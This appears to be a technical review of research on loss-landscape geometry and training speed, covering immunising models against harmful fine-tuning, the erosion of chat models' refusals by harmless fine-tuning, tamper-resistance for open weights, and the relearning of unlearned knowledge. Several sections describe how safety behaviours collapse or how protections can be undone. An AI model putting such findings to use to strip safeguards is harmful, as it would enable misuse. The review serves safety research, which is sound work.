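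The trick fails if the two sets of inputs vary in the same way. Zheng and colleagues say that no θ can work when the main directions of the two sets line up in the same order, but this is too strong, because the amount of variation along each direction also matters. For example, with entries of 10,000 and 1 for the original task and 2 and 1 for the harmful one, the directions line up, but shrinking the first feature to a hundredth of its size gives condition numbers of 1 and 5,000 respectively.

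The labels do not appear in H. At least in this setting, two behaviours that involve the same inputs but different answers therefore have the same condition number κ, even if the classifier already gives one set of answers and not the other.

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the training loss. One grows with the gap between the largest and average squared singular values of the original task's Hessian. The other shrinks as the smallest squared singular value of the harmful task's Hessian falls further below the average. They prove that, if the steps are small enough, the first penalty alone lowers the original task's condition number and the second alone raises the harmful task's, but the proof doesn't cover the two together.

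The table shows how the condition numbers changed. The "harmful" datasets are harmless stand-ins, such as photographs of cars. ResNet18 and ViT are image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet.

| Model and "harmful" task | Harmful κ multiplied by | Original κ multiplied by | Accuracy on original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.053 | – |
| Linear, handwritten digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | – |
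| ResNet18, car models | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, country of a photo | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, car models | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, country of a photo | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

Used alone, the second penalty was not selective. On the house data, it raised the harmful condition number 90-fold and the original one 72-fold.

For linear models the separation is large, and it held for all 90 pairs of digit tasks. The evidence from deep networks is weaker. A factor of 2.4 means at most about 2.4 times as many steps, and ResNet18 lost six points of accuracy in exchange. Zheng and colleagues estimated these condition numbers from groups of 100 images, fewer than the number of features, so each estimate misses most directions. They also tested only linear probing, whereas training the whole network also changes the features.

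The speed test on the house data used the best possible step size at every step, because an arbitrary step size would not have shown the difference. The immunised model learned the harmful task more slowly. But when θ is invertible, the best classifier is as good as it was before, so immunisation only slows one way of reaching it.

### Another optimiser, another speed

The figure of 2.3κ steps applies to plain gradient descent, which few people use to train language models. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) explains that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, can at best replace κ with its square root. At a condition number of 1,000, this can reduce 2,300 steps to roughly a hundred.

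Adam, the most widely used optimiser, also divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Whether this helps depends on how the steep directions lie relative to the individual weights. Podorozhny compares two Hessians with the same eigenvalues, which we can take to be 1,000 and 1. In one, the steep direction is a single weight. Rescaling the weights separately can then make the curvatures equal, which reduces κ to 1. In the other, the steep direction is an equal mixture of both weights:

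H = ( 500.5  499.5 ; 499.5  500.5 )

Both diagonal entries are the same, so nothing distinguishes one weight from the other, and κ stays at 1,000.

Rescaling each weight can reverse which of two behaviours is learned faster. Suppose behaviour A has a condition number of 1,000 with its steep direction along one weight, and behaviour B has a condition number of 100 with its steep direction at 45 degrees to the weight axes. Plain gradient descent takes about 2,300 steps for A and 230 for B. Ideal rescaling reduces A to one step but leaves B at 230.

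Adam's rescaling is not ideal because it uses the sizes of past gradients rather than the curvature itself. *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (Das, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of Adam without momentum on quadratic losses. When each steep direction corresponds to a single weight, the paper's bound replaces κ with the smaller of κ and the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, this improves the bound only if κ is above a billion, though Adam may do better in practice. When the steep directions are mixtures of many weights, Adam can be slower than plain gradient descent, and the paper's experiments include such a case.

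Measurements on real networks vary just as much. In networks that each learn to reproduce a single image or shape, Podorozhny found that Adam's rescaling reduced the condition number by factors of 16 to 887. Where Adam stalled, the condition number was still between 100,000 and a million after rescaling. *Beyond Adam* (2025) reports that adaptive optimisers often fine-tune models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them substantially faster than plain gradient descent does.

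A developer who wants to slow down misuse can't choose the optimiser or learning rate that other people will use. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) tested ten earlier methods for making a language model hard to retrain on dangerous biology, and none worked across a range of learning rates. An unprotected model took between 10 and 93 steps to reach the same score, depending on the learning rate, so a step count means little without the training settings.

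Rosati and colleagues' method uses the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described to sharply increase curvature while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. Their theory links a larger top curvature to slower training, but the bounds they cite give a number of steps that is sufficient, not one that is necessary. For example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L minimises the loss ½Lw² in one step, however large L is. In the experiments, most of the strongly protected models broke down during training rather than learning slowly, which Rosati and colleagues count as a success. The method also blocks training on any data, including harmless data, so it doesn't make one behaviour harder to learn than another.

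Rosati and colleagues prove that someone with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of protections that slow convergence, including their own, using computation that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They conclude that these protections can help prevent accidental loss of safeguards but can't give security against a determined attacker.

### How unrelated training can wear away a behaviour

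Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on something harmless, such as school mathematics, often weakens those refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a geometric explanation. (This is Max Springer, not the Springer of the overtraining experiments.)

A safety skill's score is the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. If the model starts out optimal, a small weight change d lowers this score by about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix for that skill. The few directions with the largest eigenvalues of F form the sensitive subspace. A random change to a billion weights would lie almost entirely outside this subspace, so unrelated training ought to be safe if it changes the weights in a random direction.

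Their argument against this reassurance rests on three conditions, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start:

- Nearly all of the skill's curvature lies in the sensitive subspace.
- The gradient g has almost no component in that subspace.
- The vector Hg, which describes how the gradient turns as training proceeds, does have a component there. Its size, weighted by F, is at least γ. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling.

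If training follows the gradient smoothly for a time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights move by

−t g + ½t² Hg + smaller terms

The first term has no component in the sensitive subspace but the second does, so the drift into the subspace grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

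Suppose w₁ is the sensitive weight, with a safety loss of 50w₁², and the fine-tuning loss is −w₂ + w₁w₂. At the origin, the fine-tuning gradient points only along w₂, but as w₂ grows, the fine-tuning loss also slopes along w₁. At t = 0.1, w₁ has moved to −0.005 and the safety loss is 0.00125. By t = 0.2, w₁ is at −0.02 and the safety loss is 0.02.

Fourth-power growth also starts slowly. An initial gradient component of 0.1 along w₁ would by itself move w₁ by about 0.01 by t = 0.1, twice as far as the coupling does. Keeping the first step away from sensitive directions therefore delays the damage, though it can't prevent it.

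### Where the fourth-power law can fail

The law holds at best in a window of training time. Even a small overlap between g and the sensitive subspace causes a drift proportional to t, which at the very start exceeds the t² drift. Later, the terms omitted from the expansion dominate. The derivation also assumes smooth gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling or the noise of random batches.

The proof has a more serious gap. The quadratic formula for the safety cost has an error that can be as large as t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ the proof is meant to establish. The three conditions alone therefore do not make the damage inevitable, because the safe region can curve in the same direction as the path. If the safety cost in the example were 50(w₁ + ½w₂²)² instead of 50w₁², the Fisher matrix at the origin would be the same and all three conditions would still hold, but the cost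 at t = 0.2 would be about 0.000002, ten thousand times smaller than before, and would grow with the eighth power of time. An appendix to the paper excludes this case by also requiring the coupling to outweigh the rotation of the sensitive directions during training.

The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of each part of two small language models from 100 safe responses and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a steep fall. Some of that fall was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

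They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, from the weight change Δw. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When all weights were trained, the rating for LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 school mathematics problems, to 3.65 after bad medical advice and to 4.51 after openly harmful examples. The overlap score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the others. However, it missed one set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had identified as damaging, and it was not clearly related to harm under LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

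The overlap score requires the weights after fine-tuning, so it can only diagnose damage after the fact. No one checked whether the damage grew with the fourth power of time, or measured the coupling γ. Springer and colleagues consider the necessary second derivatives too computationally demanding. But γ requires only the product Hg, not the whole Hessian, and Podorozhny obtains such products with about as much computation as two gradients. Finding the sensitive subspace of a large model would still be hard, but a partial test seems feasible.

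### Flatter after alignment, sharper after fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave openly available chat models extra safety training, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless instructions. At each stage they measured the curvature of refusals by recording the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix for each part of the network, using harmful prompts paired with refusals. Their results seem at first to show the opposite of a sharp, fragile safety region.

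Safety training lowered these eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning lowered them further in the middle layers but raised them in the last few, by a factor of 11.2 in one component of the final layer. For answering science questions, a skill used for comparison, the eigenvalues in that component rose by a factor of only 1.2.

After safety training on about 10,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. After roughly 25 updates on the harmless instructions, it complied with 59.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as comparatively mild. That is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent, but less so for Llama, whose score fell from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent.

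In their experiments, training on the harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data still raised compliance above 50 per cent in every case. This supports the idea that initial orthogonality is not enough, but only indirectly, because gradient similarity is not the same as overlap with the sensitive subspace.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but that this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. They copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it is nearly the same as copying the answer. Better evidence comes from starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase,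 which cut compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without any training.

### Do the two studies measure the same curvature?

The two sets of findings are compatible because "sharp" means something different in each. Springer and colleagues look at whether a few directions have much more curvature than the rest, while Guo and colleagues compare the largest curvature before and after training. Dividing every eigenvalue by a hundred makes the landscape flatter but leaves its curvature just as concentrated. Guo and colleagues also found that curvature was more concentrated for refusal than for the comparison skill.

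The matrices differ as well. In Springer and colleagues' theory, F averages over responses drawn from the model itself. Guo and colleagues use fixed refusals as targets, and this makes the result depend heavily on how confident the model is. For a model that either refuses, with probability p, or complies, the theoretical version is proportional to p(1 − p) and the fixed-target version to (1 − p)². If safety training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the theoretical version falls about fivefold and the fixed-target version a hundredfold. Much of the reported flattening could therefore mean only that the model had become surer of its refusals. Confidence alone can't easily explain why later fine-tuning raised the curvature in the last layers while lowering it in the middle ones, so that pattern is the more informative result. (Springer and colleagues' own experiments also used fixed responses, so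 they are closer to Guo and colleagues' measurements than to their own theory.)

Neither matrix has yet predicted a collapse. If the quadratic formula held throughout fine-tuning, a hundredfold drop in curvature would make the same weight change a hundred times less damaging. But after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless instructions, Llama complied with 59.6 per cent of harmful requests if it had received the extra safety training and 75.4 per cent if it had not. For Qwen, the extra training made compliance slightly worse, at 67.5 per cent compared with 63.6 per cent without it. The late sharpening might be a better warning sign, but Guo and colleagues measured it only after refusals had collapsed, so it could be a result of the collapse. Measuring curvature and refusals together every few steps would show which changes first.

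On a more hopeful reading, the late sharpening also suggests that refusal could be relearned quickly. A large eigenvalue in the fixed-target matrix means that refusal examples produce large gradients, so a little training on them should change the model a lot. This fits what Guo and colleagues found when they tried to repair the models, which by then rarely refused. Ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to zero after the 100 harmless instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

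## Mode connectivity

Mode connectivity describes the loss between two modes, which are low-loss solutions that training has reached, whereas curvature describes the loss close to a single set of weights. If one network has a new behaviour and another does not, we can move step by step from the weights of one to those of the other and record the loss. We need separate evidence to infer from a consistently low loss that the two networks work in the same way, or that a little training would turn one into the other. There is much less evidence for the second inference.

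### Barriers and paths

The loss barrier between weights w_A and w_B measures how far the loss on the straight line between them rises above a steady blend of the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [L((1 − α)w_A + αw_B) − (1 − α)L(w_A) − αL(w_B)]

Two networks are linearly connected if they have similar losses and the barrier is close to zero. Connectivity by a curve is a looser condition, which requires only some continuous path along which the loss stays low. To look for one, researchers often add a third set of weights, w_M, that bends the line:

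w(t) = (1 − t)²w_A + 2t(1 − t)w_M + t²w_B

They then train w_M to lower the loss at random points on the curve.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and we train it to output 1 for the input 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve the task and give the same output for every input. But their midpoint is (0, 0), where the output is 0 and the loss is ½. Curved paths between them also reach a loss of ½, because w₁ has to pass through zero on any route from 1 to −1.

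Adding a second hidden unit creates a path around the barrier. The output for the input 1 is now w₁w₂ + w₃w₄, and the two solutions become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0). At every point of the form (cos θ, cos θ, sin θ, sin θ), the output is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so increasing θ from 0 to π leads from one solution to the other at zero loss. The straight line between them still passes through the origin, with a barrier of ½. These two networks agree on every input, so a barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently.

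### Removing barriers by alignment

In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found that simple curves of nearly constant loss connect independently trained networks, even where the loss rises steeply along the straight line between them. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes a path between two image classifiers along which the training loss never exceeds 0.006.

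According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the straight line between two networks' weights usually has low loss in two situations. The first is when the networks share their early training. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 that if we copy a network early in training and then train the copies separately, a low-loss line can still connect them. The second is after alignment, which means rewriting one network's weights so that its parts match the other's, without changing what it computes.

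The simplest alignment reorders neurons. In the two-unit network, the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) describe the same network with its units swapped. Their midpoint has all four weights at ½, so it outputs ½ and has a loss of ⅛. If we swap the units in one, the weights coincide and the barrier disappears. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in neuron order account for the barriers between networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Later methods removed the barrier between some image classifiers by reordering neurons.

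Reordering can't align (1, 1, 0, 0) with (−1, −1, 0, 0) because their nonzero entries have opposite signs. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a similar but larger problem, because rotating their internal coordinates can also leave the output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) included these rotations when aligning networks. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the approach to larger models and adjusted both networks instead of one. The table shows the barriers between pairs of independently trained networks.

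| Networks | Study | No alignment | Reordering only | Fuller alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style language models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights | Li and Shen | 4.60 | – | 0.23 |

For a language model, a barrier of 4.60 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token is about 100 times lower than at the endpoints, while a barrier of 0.23 means it is only about 1.3 times lower. Aligning the Pythia models only by making their weights as similar as possible left the barrier at 4.75. It fell to 0.23 when Li and Shen trained the alignment to reduce the loss along the line. The barrier between OLMo models with seven billion weights stayed much higher, which could reflect a real difference between those models or a failure to find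 the right alignment.

Alignment also makes barriers less useful for measuring training distance. It can show that two networks are compatible after the weights of one or both have been transformed, but fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and networks that compute the same function with different weights can learn at very different speeds.

### Text classifiers that rely on different rules

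Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and the random starting weights of their last layer. All scored about 84 per cent on ordinary test sentences.

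A classifier can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. Researchers detect this shortcut with pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", where the words match but the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that relies entirely on shared words gets every such pair wrong.

Juneja and colleagues compared the models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. It can detect a ridge that the ordinary barrier misses. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in the middle.

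The 100 models formed two clusters based on the gaps. The larger cluster averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy on the word-overlap pairs, while the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6 per cent. Their ordinary accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.4 and 83.9 per cent. Both clusters usually got the word-overlap pairs wrong, so they differ in how strongly they rely on the shortcut. Sharpness was a much poorer predictor than the gaps. The clusters also appeared when Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps on training data alone, so the geometry of the current loss carried some information about behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

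The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. Among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, the clusters scored 0.436 and 0.424, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a diagnostic set of reworded questions. The gap between the clusters' ordinary test scores was nearly three times as wide, when each gap is measured relative to the spread within the larger cluster, so these clusters may mostly separate better models from worse ones. Among 48 models trained to judge grammar, one outlier accounted for all the substantial gaps.

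The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. RoBERTa had gaps of similar size but no clear clusters. In BERT, training the last layer first and then the whole network largely removed the clusters. The distance between two models' weights predicted their behaviour about as well as the convexity gap did, so the barriers may not explain the behaviour.

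Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining might explain why RoBERTa differs. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) casts some doubt on this. In its experiments on BERT and OLMo, more pretraining did not necessarily make fine-tuning more stable against small disturbances, which could still send runs to different solutions.

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are not always linearly connected, though some researchers still assume they are. The BERT models are a counterexample from real training. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states that such models are always linearly connected, as a corollary of earlier work on image classifiers, but its proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex. A region can be connected without being convex. For example, the zero-loss circle in the two-unit network is connected, but the midpoint of two opposite points on it has a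 loss of ½.

### Image classifiers with a planted shortcut

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, created a shortcut by adding a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object and making its position reveal the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained on the original photographs ignored it. The researchers could test whether a network was using the box or the picture behind it by moving the box or changing the picture. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact.

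Lubana and colleagues could connect the two kinds of network by curves of low loss on a given set of images, but not by straight lines, even after reordering neurons. Loss did not stay low along the curves when they moved the box or changed the picture. They conjecture that if no way of aligning two networks can remove the barrier of high loss on the straight line between them, the networks must use different mechanisms.

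They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without it. With small or medium learning rates, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its earlier weights and continued to use the box whenever one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. Fine-tuning at the lower rates failed to remove this reliance because the new photographs contained no boxes, so the target loss did not penalise using them.

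To remove the shortcut, they designed connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the training loss. A barrier term raises the loss along the line between the old and new weights. A matching term makes the network's internal features similar for images with and without the box. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks first trained with the box in 70 per cent of images. In the last column, the box corresponds to one label but the picture shows something else, so a high score means the network is relying on the box.

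| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in correct place | Box in random place | Picture changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| With both extra terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| With matching term only | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| With barrier term only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |

The barrier term clearly changed what the network relied on. But the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not quite fair, because the new method also used the original images with boxes, which contain direct evidence about the shortcut. The matching term alone also removed much of the reliance on the shortcut, although it achieved little on a harder dataset with 100 categories.

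A barrier also can't determine which new mechanism the network will learn. In another test, the shortcut was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph. With only the barrier term, accuracy was 74.6 per cent without the clothing and 28.2 per cent with the correct clothing. The network had learned a different mechanism, but not a useful one, because it counted the shortcut as evidence against the right answer.

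### Do connected networks share mechanisms?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two networks after they are aligned, the networks use different mechanisms. This does not imply that networks without a barrier share a mechanism, so the conjecture does not support using connectivity as evidence that fine-tuning left a behaviour unchanged.

Lubana and colleagues' proof for a small network addresses this converse, although they present it as support for the conjecture. The network adds up the outputs of its ReLU units with equal weight. Along a straight line in weight space, each unit's output on a given example is either linear or bends upwards. If the sum stays constant, none of the outputs can bend, so each unit must be active on the same training examples in the networks at both ends of the line. They argue that networks relying on features of different complexity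 can't satisfy this condition, and so can't be linearly connected.

This leaves out features of equal complexity, as they acknowledge. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example both inputs equal the correct answer. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and (0, 1) only the second. Every point on the line between them has zero loss, because the two weights add up to 1. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

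Real networks can also behave differently while being almost perfectly connected. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two training runs of one decision-making model, both from the same starting weights and on the same data. The barrier between the two resulting models was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, yet they disagreed on 8.3 per cent of decisions. The midpoint disagreed with one on 4.2 per cent and with the other on 4.7 per cent, so at most about 0.6 per cent of its decisions matched neither. The line therefore passes through mixtures of the two models' decisions, and good accuracy along it does not show that the two models decide alike.

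Networks' internal features provide similar evidence. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) finds that when two networks are linearly connected, the features of a network on the line between them tend to be close to a blend of the features of the two. But a blend can also work when the two sets of features are quite different. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that barriers between fine-tuned BERT models increase with the difference between their internal features, and takes this as a sign of real functional differences. That inference is uncertain, because *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in linear networks, internal features and function can each change without the other.

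Connectivity also depends on the data used to measure it. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) measures accuracy along the lines from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to nine versions fine-tuned on ordinary photographs. On a separate set of difficult photographs, accuracy rose along some lines and collapsed along others. Lubana and colleagues' stricter test requires low loss on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. Passing it is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but running it requires knowing which features to alter.

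### Is a connected behaviour quick to learn?

A path of low loss on the current task to weights that produce the new behaviour shows that a network could acquire that behaviour without losing the old one, but not that training would follow the path. If the current loss is zero along the whole path, its gradient is zero there too, so only the target loss can move the network towards the new behaviour.

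Connectivity on the target loss is more informative. Suppose the current weights are w, a solution w* has zero target loss, and there is no barrier on the line between them. The loss a fraction α of the way along is then at most (1 − α)L(w), so the loss must slope downwards from the start, and

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ L(w) / ‖w* − w‖

This rules out a plateau around the starting point. But we can compute the gradient on the left from the target data without knowing w*. The absence of a barrier also doesn't guarantee quick training, since a quadratic bowl has no barrier along any line but can still have a high condition number.

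A barrier doesn't imply slow training either, because training may reach other weights that produce the same behaviour. Suppose the one-unit network starts at (−1, −1) and we train it to output 2. One solution is (√2, √2), and the target loss rises from 0.5 to 2 on the straight line towards it. But gradient descent moves towards (−√2, −√2), which computes the same function, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it removes 99 per cent of the loss in seven steps.

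The experiments agree with these examples. Lubana and colleagues' method reached a solution on the other side of a barrier in 20 passes through the training data, and ordinary fine-tuning with a large learning rate also reached the other side of one. With smaller learning rates, ordinary fine-tuning usually stayed on the original side, and the network kept using the box. Juneja and colleagues found a low-loss curve between BERT models from different clusters. But when they followed models trained to recognise duplicate questions, those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly into it during training, and only some near the boundary drifted to the larger cluster. Neither study compared barrier height with the number of steps needed to learn a behaviour.

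Even if barriers did predict training time, we could measure the barrier between a network and a new behaviour only if we had weights that already produce the behaviour. Someone has usually obtained those weights by training, and so already knows how long it took. For a behaviour nobody has thought of, we have no such weights, and there are far too many directions from the network's current weights to search.

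Barriers could still help forecast which of several known behaviours a training run will end up with. Models near the centres of the clusters stayed there, so Juneja and colleagues suggest that connections between models early in training may predict their eventual strategies. Such a forecast would take a lot of preparation. Comparing 100 models with one another took 114 GPU-hours, and someone would also have to test models from each cluster on diagnostic examples to learn which strategy the cluster represents. Connectivity is easier to use when both endpoints already exist, as with a model before and after unlearning.

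## Distance from earlier weights and the return of unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove some knowledge from a network while leaving its other abilities intact. The knowledge often comes back under further training, which researchers call relearning. Unlearning is a direct test of whether geometry predicts training distance, because we know which behaviour to look for and can time its return. We usually have the weights from before unlearning, so we can measure how far the network is from a known solution. If geometry predicts training distance, knowledge should return more slowly to a network that has moved further from those weights.

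The test needs a control, because a network that retained nothing could still learn the material again. The usual control is a second network trained from scratch without the forgotten data. If the unlearned network relearns the material faster than the control learns it, some of the knowledge must have survived.

### Images that return without being shown

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then applied a range of unlearning methods to 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose atypical ones because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that photograph.

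After unlearning, accuracy on the 500 photographs was around 50 per cent, close to the control's. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks on the retained photographs alone. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the 500 photographs rose to nearly 100 per cent. The control stayed near 50 per cent after the same training, so the retained photographs alone can't explain the rise.

Siddiqui and colleagues also used photographs the network had never seen, and less of the forgotten knowledge returned than with the retained photographs.

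A linear model shows how training on a retained input can partly restore an unlearned output. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the weights are (1, 1). The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), which we want it to forget, and 2 for the input (1, 1), which we want it to keep. Unlearning moves the weights to (0, 1), so the outputs become 0 and 1. Training on the retained input alone changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 1.5). The retained output is 2 again, and the forgotten output has risen to 0.5, half its original value.

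If unlearning had moved the weights four times as far, to (−3, 1), the same training would end at (−1, 3). The error on the forgotten input would again halve, from 4 to 2. A longer move leaves a larger error, but the share that returns depends only on the move's direction. If unlearning had gone to (0, 2) instead, the retained answer would still be correct, so nothing would return.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reversal in two-layer networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network learned to evaluate a logical formula, and unlearning then removed one clause of that formula. For each neuron, they compared the weight change during unlearning with the change during later training. On average, 91 to 100 per cent of the later change lay along the same line as the earlier one,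 even when the later training did not involve the removed clause.

That figure is weaker evidence of reversal than it looks, because it doesn't depend on sign, so a further move away from the original weights would score just as high. It was also nearly as high for clauses that nobody had removed. The variables in a clause all play the same role, so training may move their weights together whatever causes the change, and any two changes would then look parallel.

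### Distance or a barrier?

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and unlearned weights, and tested linear connectivity by measuring accuracy along that line. Methods that work on a network's outputs or internal features, such as SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, hardly moved the weights, and the forgotten knowledge returned quickly. Methods that shrink the weights while training on retained data moved them further and better resisted the return of that knowledge. SCRUB's network was still linearly connected to the original, but accuracy dropped along the lines from the original to the more resistant networks and to the control.

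Since distance and barriers usually occurred together, Siddiqui and colleagues also tried methods designed to produce one or the other. One adds random noise to every weight, then trains on retained data to repair the damage. Another rewards distance from the original weights. A third adapts Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning, which raises the loss halfway along the straight line between the original and new weights.

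The third method produced the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and its networks regained the forgotten knowledge more easily than those of the two distance methods. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance the more reliable predictor. The result also shows that knowledge can return despite a barrier on the straight line.

The evidence for distance also has weaknesses. It comes from comparing methods on plots, without a correlation coefficient. On CIFAR-100, the barrier method resisted relearning well. On the larger ResNet-34, the method that rewards distance became vulnerable, possibly because Siddiqui and colleagues kept the settings from the smaller network. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, so general damage to the network may explain some of their resistance.

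Kodama and colleagues' timings show that distance is useful but has limits. The table gives the median number of passes through the training data, up to a limit of 60, before a network again recognised 80 per cent of the cases that satisfy the removed clause. Cosine distance is 0 if two sets of weights point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

| Unlearning method | Cosine distance from original | Training on the removed clause | Training on all clauses | Training on other clauses only |
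|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Subtracting a task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation into a student network | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | Never | Never |

Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. The student's weights are far from the original's, and it is by far the most resistant to relearning the clause. But distance does not reliably rank the other two methods by resistance. Subtracting a task vector moved the weights further than gradient ascent did, yet the clause returned much sooner than it did after gradient ascent when the network was retrained on only the other clauses.

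### What paths between unlearned models show

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed the straight line from original to unlearned weights in language models. The models behaved much like the original for much of the way, then changed quickly. They stopped repeating the forgotten text word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about it.

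This makes distance a less reliable predictor. If forgetting begins only in the last tenth of the line, moving a tenth of the way back is enough to undo it. Two unlearned models at the same distance from the original could therefore need to move back very different distances to recover, depending on where along the line each began to forget.

Cheng and Amiri also looked for curves between pairs of unlearned models along which performance stays good on retained data and bad on forgotten data. They often found smooth ones, but models on the same smooth curve, and so in the same basin, can score about the same on forgetting and still differ greatly in privacy. On one curve between models that had unlearned news articles, scores for remembering the articles barely changed, while a measure of whether the model reveals that it trained on them ranged from −100 to +100, where zero is best.

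The curves were less smooth for data that is hard to unlearn, with a largest barrier of 18.5 for a hard set and 10.3 for an easy one. Cheng and Amiri propose smoothness as a measure of difficulty, but a smooth curve can also connect two models that have both failed to forget. In a model with a billion weights, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 to 2.9 as the forgotten share of the data grew from 1 to 10 per cent, and unlearning worked less well.

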